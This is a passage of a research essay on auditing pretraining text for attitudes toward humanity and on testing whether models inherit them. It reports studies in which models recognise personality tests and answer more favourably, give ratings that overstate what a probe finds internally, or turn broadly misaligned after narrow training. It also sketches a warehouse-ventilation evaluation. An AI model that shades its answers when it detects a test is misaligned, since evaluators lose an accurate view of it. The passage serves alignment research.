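Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, models could often identify a personality test from a few questions, and the bias was stronger when they identified it better. It was also generally larger in newer models. A model may therefore answer a questionnaire about humanity warmly partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

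Whether the answers predict conduct matters more. A model that agrees that people are dishonest might still treat every user's claims as true. Song, Choi and colleagues, in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared questionnaire scores for eight open models with profiles based on the text the models generate, and concluded that the questionnaires are misleading.

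### Measuring judgement and conduct

Researchers can instead give a model a decision that depends on its view of someone. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) used four scenarios in which models rated how much to trust a described person. The models' ratings followed the descriptions more rigidly than human ratings did. The models also gave more weight to kindness, while people relied more on competence and integrity and often marked kindness down when money was involved.

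Describing a person in the prompt measures the model's trust in that particular person, which depends on the description. To measure trust in people generally, a researcher could leave the description out and record how much checking the model's responses require before accepting a stranger's claim. The result would reflect the model's expectations of people, and perhaps also its training in caution.

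A study of newer models suggests that they judge at least some people generously. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing for services he never provided. In different versions, the doctor stays silent or reports the fraud inside the clinic, to the authorities or to the press. Models and people rated the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale.

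When the doctor reported the fraud, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated him 0.59 to 1.59 points higher on concern for others than people did. They also rated him lower on self-interest and on the wish to harm his colleague. Google's open model Gemma 4 12B showed the same pattern. But Gemma rated a doctor who stayed silent lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others, so its favorable ratings didn't extend to every doctor.

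Wu and Shi then compared Gemma's ratings with its internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, on short texts that state why someone acted. They put the probe's scores and Gemma's ratings on one scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, the probe's score for concern for others was 0.05, while Gemma's rating was 0.79. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the two measures didn't differ significantly.

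Gemma's answers therefore seem to have overstated the virtue it represented internally, but not to have hidden a belief in malice. This conclusion is only as reliable as the probe, which looks for each motive along a single direction in one model. In the study's free-text test of a different scenario, a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers and at most 1% of Gemma's. When the story included a grudge, that wish appeared in 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers.

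Ni and colleagues asked about people in general, while Wu and Shi asked about one person in a story where reporting fraud is plainly admirable. A model could distrust people in general and still think well of that person, so the two results don't show that models went from distrusting humans in 2025 to thinking well of them in 2026.

To compare a model with its training corpus, researchers should use the same labels for both. They could give a base model several hundred neutral openings, such as the first lines of essays, letters and stories about people, and sample many continuations of each. The labelling model from the audit would then label these continuations, along with human continuations of similar openings from the corpus, using the same codebook, including who holds each attitude. Researchers would correct its errors against human labels as before. The result would show whether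 the model's writing is more or less favourable to humanity than its training text, which a correlation can't show. Repeating the test after post-training would show how much that stage changed the result.

Researchers should also test how the assistant acts without asking for its opinion. For example, it might be asked to cut a warehouse's energy costs, where the cheapest plan is to turn off the ventilation while the night staff are at work. The documents mention the staff only in a rota. A matched version replaces the staff with stock that the fumes would spoil, at the same cost to the company. Researchers would record how often the model raises the problem in each version, and whether it still does so when the warning makes its plan more expensive.

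Such a test can detect indifference, which an audit of text mostly can't. A model that reliably warns about risks to the stock but overlooks risks to the staff would be worrying even if it wrote nothing unkind about humanity. If the model does warn about the staff, the result is harder to interpret, because it may have learned only a rule about workplace safety. To attribute the warnings to a general concern for people, researchers would have to include harms that no familiar rule covers.

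## Which audit results would change expectations about models

An audit result favours one view of how models learn over another only if the two views give it different probabilities. If both make it equally likely, it leaves the choice between them where it was, however striking the number looks. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, state the rule as

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

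The Bayes factor is the probability of the result on one view divided by its probability on the other. Suppose a reader thinks two views equally likely, so the prior odds are 1. A result that is 1.2 times as likely on one view raises the odds of that view to 1.2 and the reader's belief in it to 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%. A result five times as likely raises that belief to 5 / 6, or about 83%. The reader would need nine independent results with a factor of 1.2 to move as far. By a common rule of thumb, a factor below 3 is barely worth mentioning.

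The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that how strongly a result favors one view over another depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the two views give it. A result with probabilities of 2% and 0.4% is therefore as informative as one with probabilities of 50% and 10%. The same entry describes statisticians who refuse to work with vague hypotheses, such as "this coin lands heads more than 65% of the time", because these give no definite probability to any series of tosses. The claim that models reflect their training text is vague in the same way unless it specifies how closely they reflect it.

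The three views from the previous section are that a model copies the balance of its text, that its attitudes depend on the text behind the assistant's persona, and that post-training sets them. These views concern what training does to a model, not what people have written about humanity, so any result from counting text alone is about equally likely whichever view is right. Someone who already holds one of the views can use the count to predict what a model trained on that text will be like, but choosing between the views requires measuring models as well.

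### Why one percentage isn't enough

If an audit finds only that 0.2% of the passages in a corpus are hostile to humanity, nobody can say whether that is high, because nobody knows what share to expect from writers with an ordinary regard for people. A net stance of zero isn't a neutral baseline. If people complain more than they praise whatever the subject, a net stance of −0.2 may reflect that habit rather than a low opinion of humanity. The figure also depends on the unit of counting.

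One percentage also gives an auditor only one data point to compare with a model. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x is the stance of the text, y is the stance of the model, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. With one pair, each value equals its own average and the formula gives 0 / 0. With two pairs, r is always 1 or −1 unless the two x values or the two y values are equal. Ceron and colleagues could calculate a correlation because they measured eight policy issues.

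### More targets, more attitudes, more corpora

The first of three proposed extensions to the audit is to measure stance toward other animals, AI systems and governments as well as humanity. The auditor would use the same sample, labelling model and instructions, changing only the name of the target. In an invented example, net stance on feeling is +0.5 for animals, −0.1 for AI systems, −0.2 for humanity and −0.6 for governments. The comparison shows that writers are much more negative about governments than about people, and similarly negative about AI systems and people. Without it, the figure for humanity would look like mild misanthropy.

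Some errors cancel in such comparisons. If the labelling model scores every target 0.1 too low, or if people mostly write when something annoys them, the gap of 0.4 between humanity and governments stays roughly the same. But false positives pull scores toward zero, especially for targets that writers seldom judge, so the auditor should correct each target's figures with its own gold labels before comparing them. A bias that affects only humans doesn't cancel, so the auditor still needs to run the paired-sentence test on the labelling model. Differences are also less precise than single scores. If two scores have independent standard errors of 0.05, the standard error of their difference is about 0.07.

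No comparison target resembles humanity in every respect. Animals are a good comparison for welfare and continuation, because people argue about whether a species should survive, but a poor one for moral verdict, because few people judge animals morally. Governments are a good comparison for moral verdict and trust. The auditor should report the difference from each target separately, because an average would depend on which targets the auditor chose.

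Text about animals may also affect how a model treats people. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that presented concern for animal welfare as good practice and never mentioned humans. On a 15-question test, its answers showed more compassion toward humans than those of a control model trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further training on ordinary instructions. This was a small test of a single model, but an audit that counted only text about humanity would miss such an influence.

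Measuring five attitudes toward four targets gives up to 20 comparisons between a corpus and its model. If the comparisons were independent, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.97, much narrower than with five pairs. The real interval would be wider because attitudes overlap (a writer who distrusts governments usually dislikes them too) and because some combinations, such as concern for a government's welfare, mean little and leave fewer usable comparisons. The pattern of attitudes may be more useful than the correlation, because a corpus whose writers condemn humanity but wish it well is a different warning from one whose writers would be glad to see people suffer.

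Other web corpora are so similar that even 20 pairs can't link a model's attitudes to its own corpus. An auditor therefore also needs several corpora, with a base model trained in the same way on each. Released models are unsuitable because they differ in design and training method as well as in text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training 1,050 models under controlled conditions. They used 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its data.

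The training corpora include versions of C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Dolma, and both the text and the models are public. One version of Dolma leaves out Reddit, which presumably changes the amount of casual complaint. Three other corpora mix Dolma with 25%, 50% or 75% DCLM, another web corpus. If Dolma and DCLM differ in stance and models copy the balance of their training text, the models' stance should change steadily as the share of DCLM rises.

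The 25 corpora are worth fewer than 25 independent cases, because many are variants of the same few sources. They may also differ little in stance, as the four corpora in Ceron and colleagues' study did. Small differences are easily lost in measurement error:

measured r = true r × √(V / (V + E))

V is the real variance between corpora, and E is the variance of the errors in measuring their stances. If the corpora's net stances have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, a true correlation of 0.90 would appear as about 0.64. Errors in measuring the models would lower the observed correlation further.

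Outside such suites, few developers release a full corpus. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes prompting a model with only the marker that opens a document and treating the output as a rough sample of its training text. The share of web content in these samples correlated at 0.92 with the share in the real corpora, though finer features of style matched less well. The samples don't help an auditor compare a model with its training text, because the model wrote them.

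### What each view would infer

The table lists five possible results of the extended audit. The entries are inferences from each view, not findings.

| Result | If models copy the balance | If the assistant's persona matters most | If post-training sets attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance toward humanity is very rare | The model will seldom volunteer an opinion of humanity | Little follows, since a few texts about assistants or AI could still matter | No change for the assistant |
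| Most text that takes a stance is hostile | The model will lean toward hostility | It depends on who is speaking | The base model may lean toward hostility, but the assistant won't |
| Hostility is mainly in fiction or quoted speech | The model will lean as far as if essayists had written it | The model can write convincing misanthropes, but the assistant is mostly unaffected | The assistant is unaffected |
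| Corpora differ, and their models differ in step | Expected in base models and assistants | Expected in base models, and in assistants if the corpora's helpful or artificial speakers also differ | Expected in base models only |
| Helpful or artificial speakers differ from everyone else | The assistant will follow the overall balance | The assistant will follow these speakers | The assistant will follow its post-training examples |

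Remarks about humanity could affect a model even if an audit found that they were rare. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant persona reflects on the document in light of a written list of values. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text, yet a three-billion-parameter model that saw them throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. The experiment shows that rare text can have a large effect, but equally rare ordinary remarks about humanity may have much less, because they come from many people and contradict each other, while the inserted comments all came from one persona with consistent values.

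If an audit found that most text about humanity is hostile, that would worry someone who thinks models copy the balance of views in their training text. One of Minder and colleagues' other models is weak evidence against that worry. It learned nothing from documents that a classifier rated harmful, which held 5.5% of the tokens, but it still ranked moral values much as the ordinary model did, with learning and creativity at the top. In *Alignment Pretraining*, however, filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned answers. The persona view explains this difference well, but the two experiments used different tests, and most harmful text isn't about humanity.

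If hostility were mainly in fiction or quoted speech, its likely effect would depend on how much the speaker matters. Minder and colleagues tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. First-person comments from the assistant persona improved the models' scores on a test of the written values, while third-person comments gave scores close to those of a model without comments. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared two sets of 5,400 documents on animal welfare. The set that attributed compassion to AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate than the set that didn't mention AI. Both results support the persona view, though neither involved villains or misanthropy.

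If base models differ in the same way as their corpora, that is only weak evidence that models copy the balance of their training text. A base model learns to write like its training text, so the result is likely under all three views. Suppose a reader starts with equal belief in the three views, and the result has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 under them. The reader's beliefs then become 37%, 33% and 31%, hardly different from before. If the auditor gives every base model the same post-training and the assistants still differ in the same way as the corpora, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reader's beliefs would become 60%, 30% and 10%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why it is worth testing the models after post-training too.

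When helpful or artificial speakers differ from everyone else, the direction of the difference determines what an auditor can learn. Suppose these speakers are friendly to humanity while most other text is hostile. A friendly assistant would then count against the copying view but wouldn't separate the other two, because developers already train assistants to be considerate. The opposite pattern is more useful because if artificial speakers are hostile, as in stories of robot revolts, and other writers are mostly friendly, only the persona view predicts a hostile assistant. To find either pattern, annotators would have to record whether a speaker is an AI or a helper such as a nurse or librarian, which the proposed codebook doesn't yet include.

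### Conduct, and what survives later training

Counting attitudes in training text cannot show whether a model will act on them. Even a model's description of itself, which is closer to its behaviour than training text is, can be a poor guide to how it will act. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. Those trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports identified themselves as misaligned AI systems, which matched their behaviour. Some models trained on other subjects gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned.

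A count also can't show whether a disposition will survive post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the benefit of documents about well-behaved AI lasted through post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a different result when they compared a model trained on documents about animal welfare with one trained on questions and answers about it. On their test of compassion for animals, the document-trained model scored 76.8% and the other 40.4%. After both models were trained on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the order of training matters, because they added their documents to a model that had already had post-training.

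Minder and colleagues found that whether the comments' effects survive depends on what the later training contains. The improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same persona as the comments, not when they were the original answers to the same prompts. But some of what the model had learned survived even when the team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values. The model still cited that article about a fifth as often as it otherwise would, while a model trained without the comments never cited it.

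An attitude that no longer appears in a model's answers may still be present inside it. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found that post-training kept a model's internal representation of partisanship but disconnected it from the model's output. Tam suggests that the same may happen with other values, and that such a model's good behaviour may be more fragile than it looks. Nobody seems to have tested this for attitudes toward humanity. If it holds there, an assistant could speak kindly about people and still internally represent the hostility in its training text.

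### Removing and repeating the labelled text

To test cause, researchers would have to change the text and train matched models. The previous section proposed adding documents written for the purpose. An audit makes it possible to use natural text instead, by removing or repeating the passages it has labelled. Six versions of one corpus would be enough to begin with:

1. The corpus unchanged.
2. Hostile passages removed.
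3. Favourable passages removed.
4. Hostile passages repeated several times.
5. Favourable passages repeated several times.
6. Randomly chosen passages removed, in the same quantity as in version 2.

Researchers can remove text from training without deleting it. When Minder and colleagues trained their model without harmful documents, they left the documents in place but excluded the documents' tokens from the loss. The model still processed this text as context but didn't learn to predict it, and everything else stayed in the same order. Researchers could do the same with a single passage, such as one speech in a novel, and still train on the rest of the book.

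Labelling errors limit how much of the hostile or favourable text the researchers can remove, but the contrast would still be large. Suppose 0.2% of passages are hostile and 0.3% are favourable, for a net stance of +0.20. If the labelling model finds 85% of each kind, removing the hostile passages raises net stance to +0.82, and removing the favourable ones lowers it to −0.63. With a specificity of 99%, each removal also mistakenly takes out about 1% of the other passages, so version 6 is necessary.

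All the models would then get the same post-training. If models copy the balance, the assistant from version 2 should be more favourable to humanity than the assistant from version 3, no matter who speaks in the removed passages. If post-training sets attitudes, only the base models should differ. Testing the persona view requires two more versions, one without the hostile passages spoken by AI characters and one without an equal quantity spoken by human villains. Given the results on persona matching, researchers should also repeat the test with a second set of post-training examples.

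Small models would make this practical. Magnusson and colleagues estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 1/38 as much computation as a model in *Alignment Pretraining*, or roughly 530 hours on one high-end chip. Training all six versions with three seeds each would take less than half as much computation as training one of those larger models.

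But a small experiment might miss a real effect. Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy on most of their tests could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With that much variation and three runs per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3), or 1.6 points, and would have to reach about 4.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the improvement on moral dilemmas was only about 2 points for models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 18 for the larger models. A null result from small models would therefore be weak evidence that the text has no effect. A sensible approach would be to use small models to estimate the variation between runs, then train fewer versions at a larger scale.

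### What to fix in writing beforehand

An auditor who chooses the prompt, the unit and the comparison after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 language models. A few paraphrased prompts were enough to make virtually anything look statistically significant. Even without deliberate manipulation, labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of 2,361 realistic hypotheses, and labels from smaller models did so for half. The risk was lower when the true effect was large, but an auditor of attitudes to humanity can't count on a large effect.

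The auditor can revise the codebook freely on a pilot sample. After that, the auditor should set the pilot documents aside and publish a dated plan before labelling the main sample. The plan should fix:

1. The main result, meaning one attitude, one kind of holder, one unit and one comparison target. Five attitudes and three comparison targets give 15 differences to test. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level.
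2. The labelling model, the exact prompt and several paraphrases of it, with a promise to publish the results from all of them.
3. The meaning of words such as "rare", "mainly" and "in step". "Mainly in fiction" could mean, for example, that the whole 95% interval for fiction's share of hostile tokens lies above 50%.
4. The number of gold labels, the rule for stopping, and the level of agreement between annotators below which the auditor will report no result for an attitude.
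5. The models to measure, their post-training, and the smallest difference between them that would matter in practice.
6. The probability of each possible result on each view, preferably from someone who holds that view.

The probabilities will be guesses, but writing them down reveals weak tests early. If supporters of two views assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to a result, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1.25, and the money would be better spent on another measurement. The auditor can still publish unplanned analyses if the report labels them as exploratory.
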